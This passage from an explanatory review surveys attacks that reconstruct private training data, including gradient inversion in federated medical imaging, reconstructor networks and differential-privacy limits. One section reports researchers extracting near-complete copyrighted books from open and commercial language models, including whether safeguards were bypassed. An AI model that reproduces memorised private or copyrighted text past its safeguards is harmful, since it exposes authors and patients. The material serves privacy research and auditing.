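Whether these attacks are plausible depends largely on what the clients check. A hospital that compares the network it receives with the agreed architecture would notice two extra layers at the front, and a batch size of one would be obvious in any log. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) acknowledges that active servers can extract far more than passive ones, but clients may expose them by auditing the model. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* treats active attacks as a separate threat with its own remedies, because altering a model leaves anomalies that clients can detect in the model or its gradients.

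That argument is convincing only for clients that check, and *No More Guessing* assumes that they don't. Researchers have also published changes to the model that are harder to see, so a model that passes inspection may still be unsafe. The hospitals would need to repeat the check whenever they receive new weights, since some attacks need only one round. An operator can also target one client and train normally with the others, as Boenisch and colleagues point out. The finished model may then work well, so its accuracy is no evidence that the operator trained it honestly.

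Hospitals can take some powers away from the operator by running their own fixed code, which sets the architecture, batch size and number of steps. This would block the medical study's attack, which needs extra layers and a batch size of one. Gong and colleagues consider a fixed architecture realistic because participants usually agree on it in advance, but their attack needs only control of the weights. Fixed code can't completely remove that control, because the operator has to send new weights in every round for training to work.

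Remote attestation uses a computer's hardware to prove to others which program the computer is running. If the hospitals demand this proof from the server, the operator can't secretly replace the approved program. Someone still has to verify that the approved program is safe and that nobody has tampered with its initial weights.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of all the clients' updates, which combines information from every hospital's images. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of 100 handwritten digits, the share of digits they recovered fell from 54% to 2%.

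Other attacks still work against this defence. The minibus image came from an average over far more images, and Fowl and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation then hides only whose record has leaked. A medical image may reveal even that. Ziller and colleagues note that a head MRI scan can show the shape of a patient's face, which someone could match to public photographs. Gong and colleagues gave each of ten clients a different model and recovered high-quality images despite secure aggregation across 640 images in total. The hospitals can rule out this variant by checking that they have all received the same model.

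With local noise, each hospital clips its gradients and adds noise before sending them, so the operator never sees an exact gradient, whatever model he has chosen. Of these defences, only local noise gives the hospitals a differential privacy guarantee against the operator himself.

A little noise may not stop these attacks. Fowl and colleagues found that images were still visible after they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the gradients. Noise in the bias gradient can make the operator divide by the wrong number, but this only changes the brightness of the whole image, so its content stays recognisable. Gong and colleagues still obtained rough images at ε = 10 and report that stronger noise sharply reduced the model's accuracy. However, the medical study found that very little noise stopped its own attack.

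### When the assumption fits

Assuming a trusted but active attacker is sensible for a consortium whose coordinator nobody checks independently. Hospitals may have little reason to suspect the coordinator, who could lose their trust and face legal action. But they also have to consider anyone else who might gain access to the server, and Gong and colleagues point out that a temporary breach is enough for an attack. A recovered scan would be hard to protect afterwards, because the attacker can copy it like any other file.

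Fowl and colleagues give the example of companies that let outside organisations train their own models on users' devices through an existing federated-learning service. These organisations can't change the software on the devices, but they can choose the model, which is all that several of these attacks require.

The assumption also fits hospitals that use training code or starting weights from a third party. A supplier of code can set the batch size as well as the architecture, so fixed code protects the hospital only if someone independent has examined it. A supplier of starting weights has less control over the training, but tampering is harder for the hospital to check for because it can't read millions of numbers as it would read a program.

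This assumption is much harder to justify if the hospitals write or review the code themselves, compare the models they receive and add noise locally. They should still consider a passive server, especially if their network begins with a linear layer.

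## What can an attacker recover from the finished model alone?

The clinic researcher has only the finished network. She lacks the server operator's gradients and control over training, so she is weaker than the attacker the medical study called "realistic". In experiments on image classifiers so far, attackers in her position have recovered less than he does. But people who could only send requests to a language model have recovered almost entire books, so his success is not an upper limit on practical danger.

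### Solving for a missing record

Balle and colleagues proved that their informed attacker, who has every training record but one, can recover the missing record exactly from the weights of a simple model, such as linear or logistic regression. When training reaches the best possible weights, the gradients of all the records add up to zero. The attacker calculates the gradients of the known records, and the missing record's gradient is the negative of their sum. Dividing the weight part of that gradient by the bias part gives the record.

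Suppose a hospital fits a straight line that predicts days in hospital from tumour size, using three patients. The attacker knows two of them: one had a 1 cm tumour and stayed 2 days, and the other had a 3 cm tumour and stayed 6 days. The hospital publishes the line

days = 2.5 + 0.5 × size.

The line predicts 3 and 4 days for the known patients, so its errors are +1 and −2. The errors of a least-squares line add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the tumour sizes. The third patient's error must therefore be +1, and that error times the tumour size must be 5, so the tumour measured 5 cm. The line predicts 5 days for that size, which is one too many, so the patient stayed 4 days.

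The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the missing patient, and the attack works whether or not the model overfits. But it requires exact training without added noise.

A neural network can't be solved in this way, because training can end at many different sets of weights. The informed attacker's other method is to train a model for each candidate and compare the weights, but this works only when there are few candidates.

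### The reconstructor network

Balle and colleagues replaced this search with a second neural network, which learns to work backwards from weights to images. The attacker:

1. collects stand-ins for the missing record, such as similar images from a public dataset;
2. trains a "shadow model" on the known records plus one stand-in, and repeats this for every stand-in;
3. trains a reconstructor network that takes a shadow model's weights as input and returns the stand-in used to train it;
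4. feeds the released model's weights to the reconstructor, which returns a guess at the missing record.

The researchers tested the attack on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. They trained a separate target model for each of 1,000 test images. For comparison, they measured how close each test image was to the most similar image the attacker already had. A reconstruction closer to the test image than that must contain something the attacker learned from the model. The table shows the average squared error per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

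| What the attacker has | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Weights and starting weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Model's answers and starting weights | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Weights, but not the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

An error of 0.0049 means the reconstruction typically differs from the target image by about 7% of the brightness range, compared with 17% for the closest available photograph. The reconstructor produced closer matches than the comparison image after training on about 8,000 shadow models for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, though some digits were recognisable with 1,000.

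Hiding the weights gave little protection. The attacker in the third row sent 200 images to each MNIST model, or 500 to each CIFAR-10 model, and gave the returned scores to the reconstructor.

The amount of other training data also mattered little. The attack still worked on CIFAR-10 when the training set had 50,000 other photographs and the stand-ins came from a different collection. It failed on CIFAR-10 models that used ReLUs, probably because a ReLU often sets the gradient to zero, so the target image never changes many of the weights.

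Ordinary membership inference was a poor guide to the risk of reconstruction. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 5,000 known photographs, membership inference barely beat chance after 100 passes through the data, but the reconstructor worked well. After 500 passes, membership inference improved somewhat, but reconstruction failed. A hospital that tests its model only with a standard membership attack could therefore miss what an informed attacker can recover.

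The greatest obstacle was not knowing the starting weights. The researchers trained five million shadow models, with 500 random starts for each of 10,000 stand-ins, but this did not improve the results. But many developers start from a public pretrained network, so an attacker may be able to download the starting weights.

### What the clinic researcher is missing

The clinic researcher can't carry out the second step because she doesn't have the hospital's other scans. The auditor has them, so the reconstructor's results are better evidence of what the finished weights contain than of what an outsider can extract from them.

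One experiment suggests that an attacker may not always need the other training records. A reconstructor trained on models that shared one set of MNIST digits also worked on models trained on an entirely different set. For CIFAR-10, a few new shadow models were enough to adapt the reconstructor to a different training set. The attacked networks were tiny, with 8,000 weights for MNIST and 55,000 for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers were only about 40% accurate. The CIFAR-10 reconstructor had 226 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as the model it attacked.

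Wen and colleagues describe other attacks that need no training data. In model inversion, one of the oldest, the attacker starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts it until the classifier is confident that it belongs to a chosen class. The result may show only a typical member of that class. If the network tells healthy livers from diseased ones, for example, the attacker might learn only roughly what a diseased liver looks like.

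Another attack can recover actual training images. It relies on a proof that, for certain ReLU networks with two classes, the final weights are a weighted sum of gradients at the training records. The attacker searches for images whose weighted gradients add up to the released weights. The proof assumes training with infinitely small steps, so it doesn't cover most networks that hospitals use.

### Final weights versus gradients

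Balle and colleagues also trained MNIST models with differential privacy. Even a large ε stopped the reconstructor and barely reduced the models' accuracy. With stronger privacy, the reconstructor returned realistic digits that looked nothing like the target.

That left open whether the noise had hidden the image or the attack was too weak to find it. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared two informed attackers, neither with a list of candidates, against models trained with DP-SGD. The first saw only the final weights and trained 40,000 shadow models. The second saw the noisy gradient from each of the 100 training steps and subtracted the known records' contributions. This attacker then adjusted a random image up to a million times, until the image's gradients matched what was left.

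At large ε, the attack on gradients had an error orders of magnitude smaller than the attack on the final weights. The gradient attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attack on the final weights failed at every ε that a developer might reasonably choose.

Both attackers faced the same ε, but the first had only the final weights, which reflect the total of all the steps, while the second could examine each step separately. The clinic researcher is therefore probably at a large disadvantage compared with someone who watched the training.

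The size of the gap is uncertain, because the experiment compared only two algorithms and a better attack on the weights might narrow it. Hayes and colleagues mention proofs that the final model has a stronger guarantee than the full sequence of gradients, but only in special cases that are easy to analyse. The hospital can't assume that such a proof covers its own network.

### What limits on computation add

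The proven limits on reconstruction hold no matter how long the attacker computes, but a real attacker has to train every shadow model. If the hospital's network takes a day to train on one graphics processor, training 10,000 shadow models would take about 27 years on that processor, or ten days on a thousand of them. A well-funded attacker could afford this, but a curious colleague at another clinic probably couldn't.

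Some formal work limits what the attacker can obtain rather than how long they can compute. Salem and colleagues show how to add a counter to a privacy game, so that the attacker gets no answers after a fixed number of queries. *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (2023) studies attackers who can draw only a limited number of models from the training algorithm. A hospital can enforce both limits, but it would have to set the query limit low, because Balle and colleagues' attacker needed answers for only a few hundred images.

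An attacker's computing time is much harder to limit once they have the model file. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every key or every image. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) applies this assumption to schemes that disguise each record before training. It proves general barriers to making such schemes private even against these limited attackers, and presents an attack that reconstructs data from one such scheme, InstaHide.

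*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) examines when an efficient attacker can turn a membership test into a reconstruction. Testing a list of candidates one by one works even with an imperfect test, if the test gives few false positives and finds a reasonable share of the members. The paper also constructs data for which the attack stays efficient even though the number of possible records grows exponentially, because the records fall into blocks that let the attacker search far fewer possibilities.

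For one standard class of learning problems, the paper proves that any method that is accurate on every data distribution must, on some distribution, expose at least a fixed share of its training records to an efficient attacker. A hospital therefore can't rule out reconstruction just by assuming that attackers have limited computing power, though the proof doesn't show that any particular hospital's model is vulnerable.

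Encryption also depends on limits to computation, but its designers build it on problems that experts have tried and failed to solve quickly. Ordinary training is not designed to be hard to reverse. An attack that needs too much computation today may become practical with cheaper processors, a reusable reconstructor or a better algorithm. The clinic researcher can keep the file until then, and the scan will still belong to the same patient.

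### Drawing records out of generative models

An attacker on a language model may not need shadow models, because the model's answers have the same form as its training records. According to Hayes and colleagues, researchers had extracted training text from language models by 2021 and training images from diffusion models, which generate pictures, by 2023.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, which took 394 days of GPU time in all.

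The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance will reproduce the passage in about 0.5% of attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

Chance matches fell far below even this seemingly low threshold. The researchers tested a novel published in 2025, after Meta had collected the training data for its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage fell below the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion.

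The language model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but the amount varied widely between books. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. For most of the 200 books tested, coverage was below 2% even at a threshold of 0.1%. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book.

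Exact matching also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that the model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. This matters for personal data because a letter reproduced with one wrong comma exposes its writer as much as an exact copy would.

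Hiding a model's weights and filtering its answers doesn't always prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book and repeatedly asked the system to continue. To exclude chance similarities, they counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

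| System | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing the text | Bypassed safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each system, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still under copyright. In December 2025, three months after Ahmed and colleagues warned the companies, their method still worked on some of the systems.

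These attackers had no access to gradients, no control over training and, in the commercial tests, no access to the weights. The medical study's "realistic" attacker had all three, so that attacker's results can't serve as an upper limit for every kind of model.

### Why generators differ from classifiers

A language model is trained to predict every token of a record, so memorising a passage helps it predict that passage accurately. A classifier only has to predict the right label, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information when there are ten classes, and it can do this without being able to reproduce the image. Some of the image may remain in its weights, as the reconstructor's results showed, but the attacker has to work out how to extract it.

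Repetition also matters. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models would memorise popular books more because copies and quotations appear in many places, though they acknowledge that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one such book it could reproduce only famous quotations, including passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably seen elsewhere.

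A liver scan usually appears in a dataset once, so the *Harry Potter* result is weak evidence of how easily someone could extract it. A patient's history that doctors paste into every new note is more like the famous quotation because it is repeated. Each repetition weakens DP-SGD's protection, as with the repeated documents in VaultGemma's training data. The resulting bound for personal data also depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the data.

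Famous records also make success harder to define. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) imagine a photo collection that always includes the Mona Lisa. An attacker can "recover" that picture without looking at the model, so the baseline success is 100%. Under reconstruction robustness, no attack could beat that baseline, even one that recovered a private photograph of an ordinary person. Cohen and colleagues propose testing the attacker's guess against both the real dataset and a fresh one from the same source, which would contain the Mona Lisa but not the private photograph.

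They also require an attack to be shorter than the shortest possible description of a record before it counts as proof that the record was in the model. Otherwise, the attack could contain the record itself and print it without using the model. A prompt of a few opening words that produces a whole novel easily passes this test, but a short prompt that produces "34" a thousand times fails because a one-line program could do the same.

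Genuine records are hard to tell from false ones in text, as they are in tables. Asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the same characters, the same pale figure emerging from the trees and much the same events, but none of it counted as extracted text. Ahmed and colleagues knew this because they could compare the scene with the book. Someone trying to extract a stranger's medical notes, without the originals, could easily mistake a similar invention for the real thing.

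## How much noise stops an attacker who knows nothing about the data?

The server operator controls the model but has never seen a scan. Ziller and colleagues gave such an attacker one of the strongest known attacks and measured how often it worked at different noise levels. Even the small amount of noise corresponding to an ε of a billion stopped it completely. On two of three medical datasets, networks trained with this noise were about as accurate as networks trained with none.

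This is the main evidence for training with a very large ε, but it comes from a single attack, which discards information that a more patient attacker would use.

### The datasets and the attack

RadImageNet contains about 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, which a network sorts into 165 classes. HAM10000 contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The researchers merged its seven categories into lesions that need immediate treatment (1,954 photographs) and lesions that don't (8,061). MSD Liver contains 131 CT scans, in which the network has to outline the liver and any tumours. Datasets this small are common in medicine. Ziller and colleagues note in their preprint that most US-approved medical AI algorithms were trained on fewer than 1,000 samples.

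The attack adds two linear layers to the network. The first turns all the pixels into ten numbers, and the second turns those numbers into an output the size of the original image, which the rest of the network processes as usual. The batch size is one, so the operator can extract each image by division.

The researchers then compared each original with the reconstruction closest to it and counted the image as recovered if the structural similarity between the two was above 80%. They left out RadImageNet images that were almost entirely black, because any dark picture would have matched them.

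The table shows accuracy and the three risks. For the first two datasets, accuracy is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect predictions. For the liver scans, it is the Dice score, which measures how well the network's outline overlaps with the correct one.

| Dataset | ε | σ in the attack | Accuracy | Worst-case ceiling | Relaxed ceiling | Images recovered |
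|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 0.67 | 64.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 0.34 | 68.75% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 0.267 | 69.99% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 0.054 | 70.83% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 0 | 71.83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 0.92 | 15.60% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 0.47 | 37.48% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 0.40 | 42.83% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
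| | 10⁹ | 0.02 | 51.98% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 0 | 51.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | 9.97 | Liver 42.84%, tumour 0.96% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | 1.66 | Liver 74.71%, tumour 3.01% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | 20 | 0.96 | Liver 79.06%, tumour 5.55% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 0.0054 | Liver 91.20%, tumour 29.73% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 0 | Liver 91.58%, tumour 28.38% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

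A strong privacy guarantee reduces performance most when the dataset is small. At ε = 1, the skin classifier is only a little better than guessing and the liver network misses the tumours almost entirely, whereas the RadImageNet classifier keeps 90% of its accuracy.

The σ values come from the attack runs. The networks in the accuracy column generally needed more noise for the same ε, because most of them trained on large batches. Each row therefore combines runs with the same ε but different training settings.

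For HAM10000 at ε = 20, the two ceilings are 22.30% and 0.78%, and the one attack tested recovered nothing. The missing record alone does not seem to explain the whole drop from the first ceiling to the second. If the attacker lost only the sign of the target's contribution, the Gaussian formulas would give a ceiling of about 17.5%. The rest of the drop probably comes from combining a separate magnitude test from each step, as Kaissis and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

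### Why the ceilings differ between datasets

The ceilings also depend on the baseline κ, which the main article doesn't state, but its figures limit the possible values. No ceiling can be lower than κ, and at ε = 1 the worst-case ceiling is at most about 2.7 times κ. For the liver scans, the ceilings of 0.97% and 1.66% therefore put κ between roughly 1 in 160 and 1 in 100. For the skin photographs, κ is between about 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 7,000. Both ranges fit a κ of one divided by the number of records, which is the baseline for an attacker who holds the whole dataset and has to pick out the target.

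This choice makes the datasets hard to compare. At ε = 8, the worst-case ceiling is 0.04% for RadImageNet and 17.96% for the liver scans. The second is about 450 times as high mainly because the attacker is choosing among 131 scans rather than 1.3 million images. When converted with the Gaussian formula, the ε = 8 ceilings for all three datasets correspond to a distance of about 1.5 standard deviations between the attacker's two bell curves. If the attacker had narrowed the list to ten candidates, the ceiling for each dataset would be a little over 50%.

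A large dataset therefore looks safer in the table partly because its attacker starts with a longer list of candidates. The longer list does little to protect a patient whose scan someone has already narrowed down to a few possibilities.

### Why the attack recovered nothing

An attacker with no list of candidates has κ = 0, so the worst-case formula gives a ceiling of zero however little noise there is. The formula therefore can't explain the 0% in the last column. Ziller, Riess and colleagues instead calculated how closely this attacker's reconstruction could resemble the original.

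Their attacker replaces the whole network with one unit, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. This sum also serves as the loss. The gradient for each weight is then the value of the corresponding pixel, so without noise the gradient is the image itself. With DP-SGD, the attacker receives

x̂ = βx + noise,

where x is the image and β is the factor by which clipping shrinks it. The noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of σC, so the expected squared error per pixel is at least C²σ². Clipping can add to the error by darkening the image.

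Suppose a greyscale image has 224 × 224 pixels with a typical brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Treated as a vector of 50,176 numbers, the image has a length of about 0.5 × 224, or 112. The hospital would have to set C to at least 112 to avoid shrinking it. At σ = 0.054, the noise on each pixel would then have a standard deviation of about 6, which is six times the range from black to white.

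Lowering C reduces the noise but dims the image in the same proportion, so the image is no easier to see. A squared-error limit can therefore look alarmingly small just because C is small. Correlation avoids this problem because it ignores overall brightness. After clipping, the average squared pixel value is at most C²/N, where N is the number of pixels, while the variance of the noise is C²σ². C cancels out, and the expected correlation between the reconstruction and the original is at most

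√(1 / (1 + Nσ²)).

For the greyscale image at σ = 0.054, the limit is about 8%, so the reconstruction would look like static. The main article doesn't give its image size, but at 64 × 64 pixels the limit would be 28%, and the reconstruction would still be mostly noise.

The same noise can't stop the worst-case attacker, who has candidates for the target and can measure the result along the direction of a candidate's gradient. The target can shift the result in that direction by 1/σ standard deviations, or 18.5 at σ = 0.054, which is too large to miss. The server operator has no candidates, so he has to estimate each of the 50,176 pixels separately, and at that level the noise is about 12 times as strong as the image.

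The attacker can't rely on a lucky draw of the noise either. The average of 50,176 squared noise values varies by only about 0.6% between draws, so the squared error almost never falls far below C²σ². In terms of reconstruction robustness, γ is practically zero for any η clearly below C²σ².

These limits apply only to an attacker who knows nothing about the images. Ziller, Riess and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a network trained to remove noise from images could do much better. They recommend always reporting these limits alongside the worst-case ceilings.

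### What averaging does to the protection

Training uses each record many times, so the operator may receive many noisy copies of the same scan. If he averages T copies, the image stays the same but the noise variance falls to C²σ²/T. The correlation limit becomes

√(1 / (1 + Nσ²/T)).

In an example from Ziller, Riess and colleagues with 1,000 pixels and σ = 1, the limit is 3.2% for one copy, 10% for ten and 99.5% for 100,000. To keep the limit constant as the number of copies, T, increases, σ has to grow in proportion to √T, as in the worst-case formula.

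The medical study compared each original only with the best single reconstruction, so it didn't test averaging. Its accuracy runs with differential privacy made 50 passes through RadImageNet, 100 through HAM10000 and 500 through the liver scans. If the attack runs were equally long, the operator would get about that many copies of each record. The table applies the formula to the largest ε for each dataset, with assumed image sizes.

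| Dataset | σ | Assumed image size | Limit for one copy | Copies | Limit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 0.054 | 224 × 224, greyscale | 8% | 50 | 50% |
| HAM10000 | 0.02 | 224 × 224, colour | 13% | 100 | 79% |
| MSD Liver | 0.0054 | 128 × 128 × 128 | 13% | 500 | 94% |

A person would probably recognise the lesion in a skin photograph at 79%, though the image might still miss the study's threshold of 80% structural similarity, which is a different measure. A liver scan at 94% would be fairly clear.

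To average the copies, the operator first has to find which ones show the same record. He can compare two copies by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The total is about zero for unrelated images and up to C² for two copies of the same image. With the assumed sizes, that difference is about 1.5 standard deviations for RadImageNet, far too small to find 50 matching copies among 65 million steps. It is about 6 standard deviations for HAM10000 and more than 20 for the liver scans. Scans of the same organ resemble one another, which would make matching harder, but he would have only 131 liver scans to tell apart.

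The study's attack also uses the gradient inefficiently. Its two extra layers have about 20 weights per pixel, and clipping limits the combined length of their gradients to C. The single-unit attack needs only one weight per pixel, so more of the image survives the noise.

To limit the correlation for a 224 × 224 colour photograph to 10%, σ has to be about 0.026 against an operator with one copy but 0.26 against one who averages 100 copies. The larger value is much closer to the 0.40 that gave HAM10000 an ε of 20 than to the 0.02 at ε = 10⁹. The accuracy of a classifier trained with a σ of 0.26 would probably be between the 42.83% and 51.98% in the study's table.

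### What an ε of a billion means

Loose accounting probably explains much of the reported ε. At σ = 0.02, each step that uses a photograph adds roughly 1/(2σ²), or 1,250, to ε. With a batch size of one, 100 passes through HAM10000 take about a million steps, but each photograph is used in only about 100 of them. Counting only those 100 steps would give an ε on the order of 100,000, while counting all million gives 1.25 billion, which is close to the reported figure.

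An ε of 100,000 still gives no protection against the worst-case attacker. Balle and colleagues had found that an ε of roughly the number of values in a record was sufficient protection, and Ziller and colleagues remark that their own attack failed at a much larger ε. But a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the two findings may be closer than they appear.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the ε for the liver scans but not for RadImageNet, where an ε of 10¹² would correspond to a σ of about 0.006, a ninth of the published 0.054. The attack may have used different settings, or the published figure may be a misprint. If σ was 0.006, the correlation limit for one copy of a 224 × 224 image would be about 60% instead of 8%. The 0% for RadImageNet would then depend more on the attack's inefficiency and the strict threshold for success.

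Even this attack can succeed if ε is large enough. At ε = 10¹⁵, it reconstructed 39% of the liver scans with a structural-similarity error of at most 10%, but it reconstructed none that well at ε = 10¹² or below.

### Is it negligent to train without differential privacy?

Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train AI on sensitive data without any differential privacy, since even a very large ε stopped their attack with little loss of accuracy. The evidence that the loss is small is fairly good. They found no statistically significant loss at ε = 10⁹ on HAM10000 or the liver scans, and a significant loss of one percentage point at ε = 10¹² on RadImageNet.

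However, they trained only five networks per setting, and the HAM10000 scores typically varied by about 2.5 points from one network to the next, so they could have missed a loss of two or three points. The tumour results are even weaker evidence about clinical use, because the network outlined tumours poorly with or without noise. An expert quoted in RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks* argues that usefulness in radiology also depends on reliability for subtle findings and rare conditions, where an average score can hide a loss.

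The evidence on protection is weaker because the researchers used an attack designed for exact gradients, and Swanberg and colleagues warn that attacks that work well on ordinary training may not work on private training. Even attacks that do work can fall well short of the theoretical limit. When Swanberg and colleagues tried to infer people's sex from data released with differential privacy, they succeeded 65% of the time, against an upper bound of 84%.

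Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may come closer to the ceilings. They warn readers "[not] to take our results as a carte blanche" for arbitrarily large privacy budgets. The original sentence omits "not", but the context makes the meaning clear. They advise only that a very large ε is better than no differential privacy.

The comparison also makes ordinary training look more dangerous than it usually is. Without noise, recovery on RadImageNet fell from 100% to less than 5% when the researchers kept the real batch size.

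Hospitals that can clip the gradients and add the noise themselves can also reject a network with two unexpected layers. Noise is still worth adding because it works against alterations they fail to notice.

Some RadImageNet patients also contributed several images. If these are similar, they give the operator more copies to average, which the per-image guarantee ignores.

A consortium that sends exact gradients to a server nobody checks can reasonably be called "negligent", since a little noise would stop a known attack with almost no downside. The study doesn't support saying the same of a hospital that trains its own classifier and releases only the finished weights, because the study didn't test any attack on a finished model.

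## What if the attacker knows what such data usually look like?

The clinic researcher has looked at thousands of livers, though she has no list of candidate scans. The server operator could learn nearly as much from a public collection of scans. Both know more than the attacker in the medical study, who knew only the image dimensions, but less than the worst-case attacker, who has a list of candidates that includes the target. The limits for the medical study's attacker and the worst-case attacker were far apart in the RadImageNet results.

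### Why general knowledge removes noise

An attacker can do much better without having seen the target, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the operator knows that every scan is a mixture of the same 50 patterns in different amounts. Each scan then lies in a 50-dimensional subspace, even though it has 50,176 pixels. DP-SGD adds equal noise in all 50,176 directions. The operator projects the noisy image onto the subspace by finding the mixture of the 50 patterns that fits it best. This leaves the scan unchanged and removes all the noise outside the subspace.

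The correlation limit then becomes

√(1 / (1 + kσ²)),

where k, the number of patterns, replaces the number of pixels. At σ = 0.054, the least noise tested on RadImageNet, the limit for one noisy copy rises from about 8% to about 93%.

Real scans are not mixtures of 50 fixed patterns, so the 93% is not an estimate for any actual dataset. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a more general version of the idea. Its privacy parameter ρ equals 1/(2σ²) for one full-batch step of DP-SGD. For records with d independent values, reconstruction fails if ρ is much smaller than d and becomes possible when ρ is about as large as d. If the attacker knows that the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the threshold drops from d to s. At σ = 0.054, ρ is about 171, which is far below d = 50,176 but above s = 50.

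### A diffusion model as prior knowledge

An attacker can get a more realistic version of this knowledge from a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, used this ability against DP-SGD, whose noisy gradients can be turned into just the kind of input that a diffusion model expects. Their attacker:

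1. alters the network and sets the batch size to one, as the server operator could, so that each gradient is a dimmed and noisy copy of an image;
2. restores the brightness, if necessary by trying several values;
3. finds the step at which the diffusion model would expect that amount of noise;
4. runs the model from that step to the end without adding fresh randomness, so that the result stays close to the noisy copy.

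The researchers tested the attack on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. They used existing diffusion models that had not been trained on those images. The table gives their noise levels as σ, assuming a clipping norm of 1, and adds the correlation limit for an attacker without prior knowledge.

| Noise σ | What the diffusion model returns | Limit without a prior (256 × 256, colour) |
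|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | An image close to the original | Above 4.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | A different image that shares features such as the class, the colours or the person's gender | 1.1% to 4.5% |
| 0.2 or more | A plausible but unrelated image | 1.1% or less |

A person would see little but static in the noisy copies at all these levels. Standard noise-removal software, which relies on general properties of images and isn't trained on a particular collection, also did far worse than the diffusion model.

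Schwethelm and colleagues' reconstruction errors fell between the two extremes. They were larger than those of Hayes and colleagues' attacker with 256 candidates, who usually got a perfect copy by picking the right one. They were smaller than those of the attacker with no prior, and this gap widened as the images got larger. The illustration suggests that this happens because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels but increases the number of patterns needed to describe a face by much less. A limit based on pixels therefore becomes more optimistic for larger images, although the faces in them are no harder to recover.

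The reconstructions also kept details that identified individual images. When the researchers used each reconstruction to pick the original out of 256 candidates, they succeeded almost as often as is theoretically possible for an attacker who can test the candidates directly.

The attack worked less well when the diffusion model had been trained on images unlike the target images. A model trained on ImageNet could reconstruct celebrity faces and chest X-rays, but only at lower noise levels than a model trained on similar images could handle. An operator with a general-purpose image generator is therefore less dangerous to the hospital's patients than one with a generator trained on liver scans. The attack also recovered many recognisable images from batches of 64, though only at a very low noise level (σ = 0.001).

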